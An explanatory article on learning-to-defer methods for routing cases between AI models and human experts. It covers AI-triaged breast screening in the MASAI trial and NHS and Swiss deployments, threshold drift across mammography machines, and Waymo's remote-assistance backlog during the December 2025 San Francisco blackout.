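The fixed threshold in Chow's rule works if the recipient is equally reliable on every case, but doctors find some cases harder than others. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, give the example of a model that looks for melanoma, a skin cancer, and does poorly on melanomas without pigment. A threshold would send those cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at spotting them, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer.

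Madras and colleagues called their alternative learning to defer. The system learns from past cases that record both the right answer and the person's decision, and it is trained to make the final decisions accurate, whether the model or the person makes them. They proved that the older approach is the special case in which the person's expected loss is the same in every case. The difference also matters for fairness. If a judge is biased against one group of defendants, a less biased model should hand over fewer of that group's cases to the judge, even when it is unsure. They tested the system only with simulated decision-makers, because data on real ones were hard to get.

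### The best rule for three patients

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give the best rule when all errors cost the same and referrals are free. Let η_y(x) be the probability that *y* is the right label for input *x*. The model should defer when

P(expert right | *x*) ≥ max_y η_y(x),

which means that the expert's chance of being right on this input is at least as high as the model's. This is the cascade rule of Jitkrittum and colleagues with a person in place of the large model, so if a referral costs *c*, the expert's advantage has to exceed *c*.

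The table applies the rule to three invented patients.

| Patient | Model right | Clinician right | Threshold of 0.8 | Best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark, irregular mole | 0.95 | 0.85 | keep | keep |
| Lesion without pigment | 0.65 | 0.55 | defer | keep |
| Lesion beside a scar whose history the clinician knows | 0.85 | 0.97 | keep | defer |

Both policies refer one patient. The threshold gives 0.95 + 0.55 + 0.85 = 2.35 correct diagnoses on average, and the best rule gives 0.95 + 0.65 + 0.97 = 2.57. The model alone would get 2.45 right and the clinician alone 2.37, so the threshold does worse than either alone. If each referral carried a penalty of 0.15, the best rule would leave the third patient with the model too, because the clinician's advantage there is only 0.12.

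### A training loss that recovers the rule

The system has to learn this rule from examples. Mozannar and Sontag add one extra output, "defer", to the classifier's list of labels. The network gives each option *k* a score *g*_k, and the scores become shares that add up to 1:

*q*_k = exp(*g*_k) / Σ_j exp(*g*_j).

For a training case with right label *y* and expert decision *m*, the loss is

*L* = −log *q*_y − [*m* = *y*] log *q*_defer,

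where [*m* = *y*] is 1 if the expert was right and 0 otherwise.

When the expert was wrong, the second term vanishes and the network trains as an ordinary classifier. When the expert was right, the loss falls if the network gives a larger share to the right label or to "defer", and the two compete because the shares have a fixed total. Over many similar cases, each label gains share in proportion to how often it is right, and "defer" gains in proportion to how often the expert is right. If the expert's chance of being right is *e*, the average loss is lowest at

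*q*_y = η_y / (1 + *e*) and *q*_defer = *e* / (1 + *e*).

Both shares have the same denominator, so "defer" has the largest share exactly when *e* is larger than every η_y, and this is the best rule. For the patient with the scar, the shares are 0.85/1.97 = 0.43 for the model's diagnosis and 0.97/1.97 = 0.49 for "defer", so the system defers. For the lesion without pigment, they are 0.42 and 0.35, so the system uses the model's diagnosis.

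A simpler method trains the classifier alone, estimates the expert's accuracy separately, and defers when the expert seems more likely to be right. With perfect estimates, it would make the same decisions as joint training, but Mozannar and Sontag show that it can make poor use of a limited model. In their example, a straight line can separate sick people from healthy ones in the smaller of two groups but not in the larger, where the expert is always right. A linear classifier trained on everyone will probably fit neither group well. If it is trained together with the deferral rule, it can leave the larger group to the expert and concentrate on the smaller one.

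The proof that the loss recovers the best rule assumes a model flexible enough to represent any function. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) describe later work showing that the guarantee can fail for limited models. Even if some model of the chosen type would make no errors when paired with the expert, minimising the 2020 loss may not find it. They derive losses for which minimisation is guaranteed to find such a model, including for systems with several experts.

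### How CoDoC learns where to defer

Hospitals usually cannot retrain a diagnostic AI together with a deferral rule, because regulators may require the AI to stay fixed and manufacturers protect their code and data. Google's CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow) leaves the AI unchanged and learns only when to rely on it. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) describe the system in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, a preprint of a paper that *Nature Medicine* published in 2023.

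For each past case, CoDoC needs the AI's score between 0 and 1, the clinician's decision, and the true outcome from a biopsy or other follow-up. It never uses the medical images. According to *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023), a few hundred cases are typically enough.

The AI reports disease when its score is above a set operating point. For each possible score, CoDoC estimates whether clinicians did better than the AI on past cases with similar scores. It defers to the clinician at scores where clinicians did better, which are often in the middle of the range.

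Suppose the past cases include 100 women with cancer and 10,000 without. One narrow band of scores, just above the operating point, contains 10 of the women with cancer and 200 of the others. The AI would call all 210 back for further tests. The clinicians called back 9 of the women with cancer and 40 of the others. Deferring in this band lowers sensitivity (the medical term for recall) by 1 percentage point, but lowers the false positive rate by 160/10,000, or 1.6 points. CoDoC defers if the hospital weights the two rates equally, but uses the AI's decision if the hospital gives sensitivity three times the weight.

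Real tuning sets may contain so few cancers that most narrow bands have one or none. Threshold search, an earlier method, tries many pairs of cut-offs and keeps the pair that would have worked best on past cases. With little data, many pairs tie, and the method has no good way to choose between them. CoDoC first smooths the score distributions, which gives a single set of cut-offs. The two methods performed almost identically with large tuning sets, but CoDoC did better with a small US set.

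### Results in breast screening

In the UK, two readers examine each mammogram, and a third opinion may settle disagreements. Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on mammograms from 25,856 women in England, taken between 2012 and 2015. Biopsies confirmed cancer in 414 of the women within 39 months. CoDoC either accepted the AI's result or deferred to the human readers' original decision.

Compared with double reading, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives at the same false-negative rate and reduced clinicians' work by 66%. Human reads fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman, which implies that no person would look at the mammograms of about two thirds of the women. Call-backs for further tests fell from 48 to 41 per 1,000.

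| Arrangement | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 64.9% | 6.1% |
| First reader alone | 62.7% | 7.2% |
| Double reading | 67.6% | 3.9% |
| CoDoC with double reading, set to reduce false positives | 68.3% | 3.1% |
| CoDoC with double reading, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 4.9% |
| CoDoC with one reader, set to reduce false positives | 64.4% | 3.5% |

The fall from 3.9% to 3.1% is a reduction of about 20%, somewhat less than the headline figure. Either way, this version of CoDoC did at least as well as double reading on both measures.

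The other two versions have trade-offs that the preprint understates. In its statistical tests, a result counts as no worse if the data rule out a drop of more than five percentage points, which is a lot in a screening programme. The version set to find more cancers would have found about 14 more than double reading, but also called back about 250 more women without cancer. The version with one reader needed only 0.15 human reads per woman, and the preprint describes it as more accurate than double reading. But it would have missed about 13 more of the 414 cancers.

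CoDoC also worked with another developer's AI, on mammograms from New York. It matched the radiologists' sensitivity of 96.7%, lowered the false positive rate from 15.5% to 9.1% and more than halved the number of human reads. The test set contained only about 30 cancers, so a sensitivity of 96.7% corresponds to one missed cancer.

In a test of distribution shift, the first AI did worse at an American screening centre that had contributed nothing to its training. After tuning on 8,783 local cases, CoDoC had a false positive rate 3.2 points lower than the centre's own readers, with 55% fewer reads. Dvijotham and colleagues report that CoDoC improved on both the AI and the clinicians even when they tuned it on only 40 local cases. Forty random cases from that centre would contain fewer than one cancer on average, so a hospital could hardly rely on them unless it deliberately included cancers.

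### Tuberculosis screening in Dhaka

The tuberculosis evaluation used chest X-rays of 23,954 people at three screening centres in Dhaka, Bangladesh. The X-ray helps staff decide who needs Xpert, a more expensive laboratory test, and the Xpert result served as the true outcome. Five commercial AI systems and a group of three radiologists had read the X-rays.

CoDoC reduced false positives by 5% to 15% for three of the five AI systems, with no significant loss of sensitivity. It needed a radiologist's reading for one in every three or four people. The AI systems alone needed no readings, so CoDoC added human work here, whereas it reduced human work in breast screening.

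CoDoC brought no improvement for the other two AI systems, which were the most accurate. To test whether a better deferral rule could have helped, the researchers let CoDoC defer in up to ten separate bands of scores and trained it on the test cases themselves. Even with these unfair advantages, it hardly improved on the AI alone. The radiologists must have been right on some cases that these systems got wrong, but the scores did not show which ones. A hospital could run the same check on its own records before paying for a deferral system.

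### Replaying past decisions

All these results come from simulations. Dvijotham and Cemgil call the research "purely theoretical" because no clinician ever received a case from CoDoC. When the system deferred, the researchers looked up the decision the clinician had made years earlier while reading an ordinary mix of cases.

A reader who gets only the cases that an AI found difficult may behave differently, for example by calling back more women. This change could show up in live screening, as in Sweden's MASAI trial, but not in simulations that replay old decisions. The simulations also assume that a clinician is always free to take the next case.

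CoDoC generalised to readers whose decisions it had not learned from. In the English data, it improved the sensitivity or the false positive rate of each of these readers, and raised sensitivity by 5.4 points on average. But these readers worked in the same screening programme, so the result is only weak evidence that CoDoC would generalise to clinicians with different training or habits.

### Experts who get tired

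Accuracy measured from past decisions also averages over a clinician's good and bad hours. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists whose false positive rate on mammograms rose from 17% in the early morning to 28% in the late morning. If a model has a 0.80 chance of being right about a case, and a radiologist's chance falls from 0.85 at nine o'clock to 0.75 at noon, the system should defer the case at nine but let the model decide it at noon.

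Mou and colleagues therefore model the expert's chance of being right as depending on time as well as the input. One version of their system has a separate "defer" output for each point in the working session. The other uses a recurrent network, which carries information from one case to the next. Its inputs include whether the expert was right on the last deferred case.

They tested both on chest X-rays, with a simulated radiologist who tired during each day and recovered less towards the end of the week. Averaged over 14 findings, the AUROC of the combined system rose from 0.792 with an ordinary deferral rule to about 0.837 with either version. The researchers exaggerated the drift to make differences between methods easier to see, so the gain for a real radiologist would probably be smaller.

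Most of the improvement came from learning the expert's usual timetable. On a task using everyday photographs, the recurrent version beat the ordinary rule by 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points. Withholding all feedback about the expert's recent answers lowered its score by at most 0.36 points. Feedback became more useful when the expert had an unexpected bad spell.

Timely feedback would be hard to get in breast screening, where it can take years to learn that a cleared woman had cancer. The system also gets feedback only on cases it defers, so if it stops deferring to a tired expert, it can't detect when the expert recovers. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally deferring a case to check.

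### One expert who suits most cases

A system with several experts can learn to ignore the ones it rarely needs. Cortes, Mao and colleagues call this expert imbalance in *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (2026). If one expert is the best choice for most inputs, a router can do fairly well by sending nearly everything to that expert, so training does little to teach it the exceptions.

Their method, MILD, changes the penalty for passing over the right expert. For a training case that suits expert *k*, the loss is

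log Σ_j exp((*f*_j − *f*_k) / ρ_k),

where *f*_j is the router's score for expert *j*. A smaller ρ_k makes the loss rise faster when the router prefers someone else. The theory sets ρ_k roughly in proportion to the cube root of the number of cases that suit the expert. An expert who suits one eighth as many cases as another therefore gets half the ρ, and passing over that expert by a wide margin costs about twice as much.

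In one test, three simulated experts covered 70%, 20% and 10% of a set of images. An existing method sent only 0.04% of the images to the third expert, while MILD sent 10.07%. Despite this large change in routing, the error rate fell only from 34.9% to 33.7%. The gain was larger on photographs of house numbers, where the error rate fell from 4.7% to 2.5%.

All the experts in the study were simulated or were other models. A hospital with one general radiologist and one specialist in a rare disease could have the same problem, and would probably have very few past cases from which to learn when the specialist is needed.

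### Comparing where the model and the expert do well

CoDoC bases its decisions on a single score from the AI. In *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026) also leave the original model unchanged, but they train a small network to decide whether to defer based on all of the model's output probabilities.

They reweight the training cases in two ways, once to favour cases that the model handles well and once to favour cases that the expert handles well. A case on which the model has loss ℓ gets the weight exp(−ℓ/γ), where a smaller γ makes the weighting more extreme, and the expert's weights work the same way. The small network learns to tell the two weighted sets apart. Its score then indicates the ratio

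(model's average weight at *x*) / (expert's average weight at *x*),

and the system defers when this ratio is low.

Suppose the loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, and γ = 0.5. A right answer then has a weight of 1, and a wrong one has a weight of *e*⁻² = 0.135. For the lesion without pigment in the earlier example, the model's average weight is 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.135 = 0.70 and the clinician's is 0.61. The ratio of the model's average weight to the clinician's is 1.14, so with a threshold of 1 the system uses the model's answer. For the lesion beside the scar, the ratio is 0.89, so the system defers to the clinician.

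A hospital could change how often the system defers by moving the threshold, without retraining anything. With a loss like the 2020 one, developers may have to retrain the model whenever the penalty for referring a case changes.

Soen and colleagues tested the method on everyday photographs and medical images, with larger networks as the experts. On clean data it did about as well as the alternatives. When they added wrong labels, made some classes rare or gave the expert a narrow speciality, it usually came first or second. On skin images with a specialist expert, the model's confidence was a very poor guide to when to defer. Jitkrittum and colleagues had found a similar problem with an expert that specialised in dogs. Their remedy, a network that predicts the expert's advantage directly, sometimes did better than Soen and colleagues' method but failed on one set of tissue images.

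### Inputs unlike the training cases

Learning to defer differs from OOD detection because its density ratio carries no information about how unusual an input is. Each reweighted set has a density equal to its weight multiplied by the density of the original data, *p*(*x*), which cancels when the system divides one density by the other. Li and colleagues recommend a ratio of the same form for detecting OOD inputs, but theirs compares familiar inputs with inputs from somewhere else, while both halves of the ratio in learning to defer describe familiar cases.

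A learned rule still gives an answer for an unfamiliar input, but it bases that answer on past cases that may have little in common with the input. Suppose someone mistakenly feeds a chest X-ray to a mammography AI, which gives it a score of 0.02. Nearly everyone with a score that low in CoDoC's past cases was healthy, so CoDoC accepts the AI's result and no clinician reviews the image.

Learned rules can also fail on milder changes. Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, compared two learned rules with five measures of a model's uncertainty. The model's task was to detect glaucoma, an eye disease, in a collection of about 101,000 retinal photographs. One learned rule mostly deferred images of diseased eyes, whether or not the model classified them correctly. When the researchers added noise to the images, the same rule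 consistently deferred those that the model would have got right, and the model did worse on the rest as the rule deferred more.

The best uncertainty measure, which samples ten slightly different versions of the network and checks whether they disagree, kept working on noisy images. With another measure, based on randomly switching off parts of the network, the system did worse as it deferred more images, even ordinary ones. Measuring uncertainty therefore does not guarantee good deferral.

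This comparison leaves out the main advantage of learning to defer. Wundram and Baumgartner scored only the images that the model kept, which in effect assumes that the specialist never errs, so a rule could gain nothing by keeping cases that specialists get wrong. They also tested the models on photographs from an unfamiliar camera, but every model classified these too poorly for the test to be informative about deferral.

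Jitkrittum and colleagues left out-of-distribution inputs to future work. CoDoC adapted to the new American centre only after tuning on cases from there. A density score placed in front of CoDoC would probably catch the stray chest X-ray, but it would not show whether clinicians at a hospital with a new scanner read the new images better than the AI does. To find that out, the hospital needs a fresh set of cases with known outcomes.

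## Mammogram triage in live screening: the MASAI trial and the NHS deployment

The tests of CoDoC used past decisions, but the MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested AI triage during live screening in southwest Sweden. It randomly assigned women either to AI-supported screening, in which radiologists read mammograms that an AI had already sorted, or to the usual reading by two radiologists. The trial enrolled women at four sites between April 2021 and December 2022, and its analysis covers 105,915 of them.

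### How MASAI divided the reading

Transpara, a commercial AI system, gave each mammogram in the AI group a cancer risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score and, for the higher-risk mammograms, could also switch on marks over suspicious areas. They made every decision about whether to call a woman back for further tests. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. Before each session, a radiologist rolled a die to decide which group's mammograms to read.

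Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, report that the AI group needed 61,248 readings, 44.2% fewer than the comparison group's 109,692. The routing rule accounts for almost all of the AI group's total. Each of the 53,043 women needed one reading, and the 3,800 mammograms that scored 10 and the 368 that the AI failed to score needed a second. The radiologists also held 2,023 consensus meetings, in which two of them reassessed a difficult case. Counting each meeting as two readings brings the sum to 61,257, nine more than the reported total.

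A year later, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the trial's main result, which concerns interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

| | AI-supported | Two radiologists |
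|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

### What non-inferiority means here

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that AI triage was not much worse than the usual method. The researchers decided in advance to accept at most 20% more interval cancers, taking into account the saving in radiologists' work.

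The AI group had 0.88 times as many interval cancers as the comparison group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is below the limit of 1.20, so AI-supported screening passed the non-inferiority test. The confidence interval includes 1, so the trial does not show that AI support reduces interval cancers. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the absolute difference as between 0.70 fewer and 0.28 more interval cancers per 1,000 women.

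Most of the rise in sensitivity comes from extra cancers found at screening, some of which might never have caused harm. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group than in the comparison group, while the rates imply about 11 fewer interval cancers (82 versus 93). Hernström and colleagues found no increase in low-grade in situ cancers, which is somewhat reassuring because these are the most likely to lead to unnecessary treatment.

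The trial also cannot separate the effect of triage from the effect of the AI's other help, because radiologists in the AI group knew the risk scores and could see the AI's marks. A single reader normally finds slightly fewer cancers than two, so this help probably more than made up for the missing second reader.

### Routing by risk

An interim analysis of the first 80,000 women, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023), shows most clearly how the routing worked. The table covers the women in the AI group whose mammograms got a score.

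| Risk score | Women | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 | one |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 | one |
| 10, below the highest-risk group | 2,385 | 72 | 30 | two |
| 10, highest-risk group (about 1% of women) | 490 | 136 | 278 | two |

The scores concentrated second readings where cancer was most common. But a score of 10 means that the AI rates cancer as likely, not that its rating is uncertain, so a cancer that the AI cannot recognise gets a low score and only one reader, while an obvious tumour that it handles well gets two.

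Lobular cancers, which can be hard to see on a mammogram, may be an example. Screening found 31 invasive lobular cancers in the AI group and 40 in the comparison group, although it found more cancers overall in the AI group. The difference in lobular cancers could easily be due to chance. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the AI may give these cancers low scores, but note that an earlier study does not support this.

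MASAI is good evidence for allocating radiologists' attention by predicted risk, but it did not test OOD detection. The system did not check whether a mammogram lay outside the AI's competence. It sent 368 mammograms without a score to two readers, but only because the AI had visibly failed on them. All the images came from one model of mammography machine, so the trial could not show how the AI would perform on images from an unfamiliar one.

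### Google's system in the NHS

The NHS evaluation ran into unfamiliar images. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested a Google system that would replace the second of two human readers. The system makes its own recall decision, and a panel can settle disagreements with the first reader. As a basic competence check, it rejects mammograms with breast implants, missing or extra views, or images that are too small, and a second person would read these instead.

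The researchers first ran the system on 115,973 past mammograms from five screening services, most of them from 2015 and 2016. Its sensitivity was 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader, and its specificity was 94.3%, compared with 95.2%. These sensitivities are much lower than MASAI's because they include cancers found up to 39 months later, including at the next screening. In a simulation, using the AI as the second reader cut reading time by 32% and raised the number of cancers found by about 18%, although the panels had 60% more reading.

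The researchers then ran the AI prospectively on 9,266 cases at 12 sites in London between November 2023 and February 2024. It read each new mammogram, usually within 20 minutes, but its results did not affect anyone's care. They had set its thresholds using images from about 2016. They wanted the AI to call back at most two percentage points more women than the first reader did, and after about two weeks they checked whether it was within that limit.

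| | AI, original threshold | First reader | AI, new threshold | First reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1 | 11.3% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2 | 12.3% | 5.3% | 10% | 4.7% |

The AI was recalling more than twice as many women as the first readers, so the researchers raised its thresholds. This brought service 1 within the target, but the gap at service 2 was still more than five points.

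The AI could still tell cancers from healthy breasts as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.98 on both the old and the new mammograms when the researchers counted cancers the same way. But its scores had shifted relative to the thresholds. One cause was a newer model of Hologic machine. In the past mammograms, the AI called back 10.9% of women imaged on that model and 6.3% of those imaged on the older one, so a breakdown by machine might have given some warning. Human readers had also become stricter about whom they called back, and the mix of patients had changed.

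The researchers used the call-back rate because they could measure it immediately. Service 1 had 1,358 cases in the first period. At 6.5%, its average rate on the past mammograms, the AI would have called back 88 women, and chance would rarely have changed that number by more than about 20. It called back about 153. Missed cancers would have taken far longer to notice because the whole run included only 73 cancers found at screening.

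### How a threshold fails while the ranking holds

If a software update lowered every score in MASAI's interim analysis so that only the highest-risk group still scored 10, the women would stay in the same order and the AUROC would not change. An update could instead raise the scores, so that everyone who used to score 8 or 9 would score 10.

| Scores | Women with two readers | Cancers among women with one reader | Per 1,000 of those women |
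|---|---|---|---|
| As in the trial | 2,875 (7.2%) | 36 | 1.0 |
| Lower | 490 (1.2%) | 108 | 2.8 |
| Higher | 9,226 (23.2%) | 6 | 0.2 |

When scores fall, three times as many cancers depend on a single reader, but the radiologists' lighter workload may look like an improvement. If one reader misses a tenth of the cancers that two would find, the number missed rises from about 4 to about 11. If nobody read the low-scoring mammograms, all 108 cancers would be missed. Higher scores reduce the risk to women whose mammograms get only one reader, but add 6,351 second readings.

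Recalibration fixes either problem by moving the threshold until 7.2% of women again get two readers. Because the order hasn't changed, these are the same women as before.

### One AI, three machines

A Swiss screening programme shows how large such shifts can be. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (August 2026), Blum, Morant and colleagues ran a commercial AI, which scores each mammogram from 0 to 100, on 22,673 past mammograms from three machines. They compared a single threshold of 23 with a separate threshold for each machine.

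| | Siemens | GE | Philips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median score | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Flagged, single threshold | 23.5% | 22.7% | 5.0% |
| Sensitivity, single threshold | 90.5% | 90.5% | 65.7% |
| Best threshold for the machine | 37 | 30 | 16 |
| Flagged, own threshold | 12.9% | 17.2% | 8.4% |
| Sensitivity, own threshold | 87.8% | 90.5% | 77.1% |

With a single threshold, the AI missed 12 of the 35 cancers on the Philips machine, while two radiologists had missed 2. Separate thresholds reduced the AI's misses to 8 and cut the total number of flagged mammograms by almost a third. Blum and colleagues suggest that some machines may be unsuitable for the AI, and they suspect that its training data included few Philips images.

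That may be right, but the evidence is weak. The method for choosing thresholds gave sensitivity and specificity equal weight, and the average of the two was 84.6% on the Philips machine, not far below 86.8% on GE and 87.7% on Siemens. A lower Philips threshold might have caught more cancers but also caused more false alarms. The researchers also chose and tested the thresholds on the same mammograms, so the results probably overstate the benefit of separate thresholds.

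A correction that works for one AI may be wrong for another. Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, tested three AI systems on Swedish mammograms. Applying a threshold set on GE images to Philips images raised the false positive rate by 63–442%. The reverse mistake reduced the number of cancers detected by 13–33%. The Philips images therefore needed a higher threshold than the GE images in Sweden, but a lower one in Switzerland.

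#### Recalibrating without diagnoses

Hospitals can't wait years for diagnoses each time they replace a scanner, so *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* (Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that recalibrates using only the model's scores. It matches the distribution of scores on the new scanner to that on the old one. For example, if 90% of scores were below 40 on the old scanner and 90% are below 25 on the new one, the method converts a 25 into a 40. It needed mammograms from about 250 women and largely restored the intended balance between sensitivity and specificity on three unfamiliar scanners.

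Matching the scores to the old distribution works only if the images have changed but the patients haven't. If a clinic begins to screen older women, who have more cancer, the scores should rise. Matching would then hide a real increase in risk and leave some of these women with fewer readers than they need.

Recalibration also cannot repair a ranking that has become worse. Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026) pooled 14 of the 26 studies in their review, *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, and found an average AUROC of 0.89 for AI working alone. They estimated that the AUROC in a new setting could plausibly be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.96. A programme at the bottom of that range would need a different AI or more training for its current one.

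### Watching the whole population

A system that routes one mammogram at a time cannot detect this kind of shift from the scores it uses. In the Swiss data, a score of 3 fell in the lowest quarter of scores from the Siemens machine but was the median for the Philips machine. The difference appears only when someone groups many scores by machine, and the Swiss programme did not know about it until researchers grouped the scores this way.

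A density score might identify images from a new machine as unusual, but it could flag nearly all of them, and the hospital could not tell from it whether to raise, lower or keep the threshold. A statistical guarantee on a threshold set with the 2016 images would also not have held after the shift.

Simple counts can reveal a shift within weeks. In MASAI, 7.2% of mammograms scored 10, although the AI's calibration was meant to put about 10% at each score. The difference may have been harmless, but detecting it didn't require waiting for a diagnosis. The trial's staff also watched the overall call-back rate, because a fall below the clinic's earlier average of 2.1% could have meant that radiologists were missing cancers.

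The counts need to be separate for each machine and site. The Swiss AI flagged 18.6% of all mammograms but only 5.0% of those from the Philips machine, a difference hidden by the overall average. It also helps if people keep reading the same cases as the AI, because a programme that let the AI decide alone would have no human results for comparison. In London, the first readers called back about 4% to 5% of the women while the AI called back 11% to 12%, so a change in the patients could not fully explain the AI's rate.

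Unlike case-by-case checks, population monitoring is poor at catching a single strange image, because one image barely changes an average. It can also be slow to reveal harm to small groups. Kelly and colleagues found that call-back rates varied a lot from week to week, and that two months of data were not enough to judge whether the AI was fair to different groups of women. They estimate that measuring sensitivity to within five percentage points requires 10,000 to 15,000 mammograms from each group, which is more than the 12 London sites contributed in total.

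## Waymo's requests for human help during the San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco changed driving conditions for hundreds of driverless taxis in one afternoon, whereas the shifts in mammography built up over months or years. Waymo, a sister company of Google, had built its cars to request human help when a situation was unclear. The cars sent so many requests at once that the people answering them could not keep up, and cars stood in the road waiting for a response.

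### How a car asks for help

In a February 2026 letter to US senator Edward Markey, Waymo describes how its remote assistance works. When a car encounters an ambiguous situation, it sends a question to a shared pool of human agents, and the system assigns it to one who is available and trained in that kind of request. The agent may check whether the car is clean or suggest a path around an obstacle. The answer usually arrives within seconds, and the car's software decides whether to use it.

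The car stays in control while it waits for an agent to reply, and Waymo reports that the software resolves the vast majority of requests before the reply comes. Agents do not steer the cars or watch them continuously. Specially trained staff can prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, but they had never done so outside training.

Waymo's human agents only supply information and the model still decides, whereas in CoDoC the clinician makes the final decision on a deferred case. Waymo's cars sometimes request help as an extra check even when they could confidently proceed, which causes little delay as long as agents are available.

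### What happened on 20 December

A fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. The timeline below combines the account Waymo (2026) filed with California's utilities commission and the city's response, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first traffic lights go dark |
| 14:20 | Firefighters arriving at the substation find a Waymo car blocking traffic and have to move it |
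| About 15:00 | Waymo starts returning cars to depots because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 17:00 | Requests for confirmation rise far above their usual level |
| 17:14 | An ambulance sets out, and a disabled Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
| 17:32 | Firefighters set out for a building fire, and a Waymo car blocks one of their units |
| 17:55 | Waymo suspends its ride service |
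| 18:00–20:00 | The city receives the most reports of problems with driverless cars |

Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. They could do this without human help, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But they sometimes asked a human agent to confirm that it was safe to go, and waited for the answer. When requests surged, answers took longer and some cars stayed at the junctions.

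Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, about two per car. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. At least 63 cars needed someone to retrieve them, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority. Its summary also says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that is the number of stops, not cars. Waymo did not say how many stops happened because a car was waiting for a human agent. Some had other causes, such as ordinary traffic jams.

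The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymo cars blocked public transport, delaying one vehicle by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent over two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold, including one call that lasted 53 minutes. The city warns that its records probably miss many incidents, and that it is hard to separate the harm done by stopped cars from that done by the power cut.

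At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised and blamed the surge in requests for both the slow answers and the slow hotline. The surge explains much of what happened that evening, but not why firefighters had to move a car at 14:20, more than two and a half hours earlier. The hotline had also failed during an emergency in June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls lasting 38 minutes in total without getting an effective response.

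Waymo introduced the confirmation checks when it had far fewer cars. It has since added a way to mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there can cross dark junctions with fewer requests. It also has an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. The alert can reveal a shift in conditions, as the counts can in a screening programme.

### Why the agents fell behind

Case-by-case deferral works if hard cases arrive more or less independently. A badly parked lorry confuses a car in one street and a lane closure confuses another car an hour later, so the number of requests across a large fleet stays fairly steady. Waymo sets its staffing by city, time of day and expected mileage, which suits steady demand, but a blackout presents every car in the area with the same problem at once.

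A queue calculation shows how much difference this makes. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports a fleet of 3,000 vehicles and about 70 agents on duty worldwide in February 2026. The calculation uses invented request rates and handling times, because all seven companies questioned in a Senate investigation refused to disclose how often agents step in.

Suppose all 3,000 cars are on the road, each drives for an hour between requests and stands still until it gets an answer, and an agent spends 30 seconds on each request. The fleet then sends about 50 requests a minute, which keeps 25 agents busy, while 70 agents could answer 140 a minute. If the requests are independent, the standard deviation of the number per minute is about √50 ≈ 7. A minute with 140 requests would be nearly 13 standard deviations above the average, so the company appears to have far more staff than it needs.

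Now suppose 800 cars are in a blackout and each asks for confirmation after every four minutes of driving. If *R* is the time in minutes from a request to its answer, an affected car sends one request every 4 + *R* minutes and any other car sends one every 60 + *R* minutes. The queue settles when requests arrive as fast as the agents can answer them:

800 / (4 + *R*) + 2,200 / (60 + *R*) = 140, which gives *R* ≈ 3.6 minutes.

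| Situation | Requests answered per minute | Time to an answer | Cars standing still |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 50 | 0.5 minutes | 25 |
| Blackout | 140 | 3.6 minutes | 500 |
| Blackout, each request takes an agent 60 seconds | 70 | 15.6 minutes | 1,090 |
| Blackout, affected cars ask a quarter as often | 85 | 0.5 minutes | 42 |

Doubling the handling time more than quadruples the wait. If agents answer requests in the order they arrive, about 125 of the 500 stopped cars in the second row are outside the blackout, because all the cars share the same pool of agents. Keeping up with the requests would take at least 107 agents. If the affected cars send requests a quarter as often, the backlog disappears without extra staff. Waymo's blackout marker is therefore a sensible fix, but it works only for situations that someone has thought to mark.

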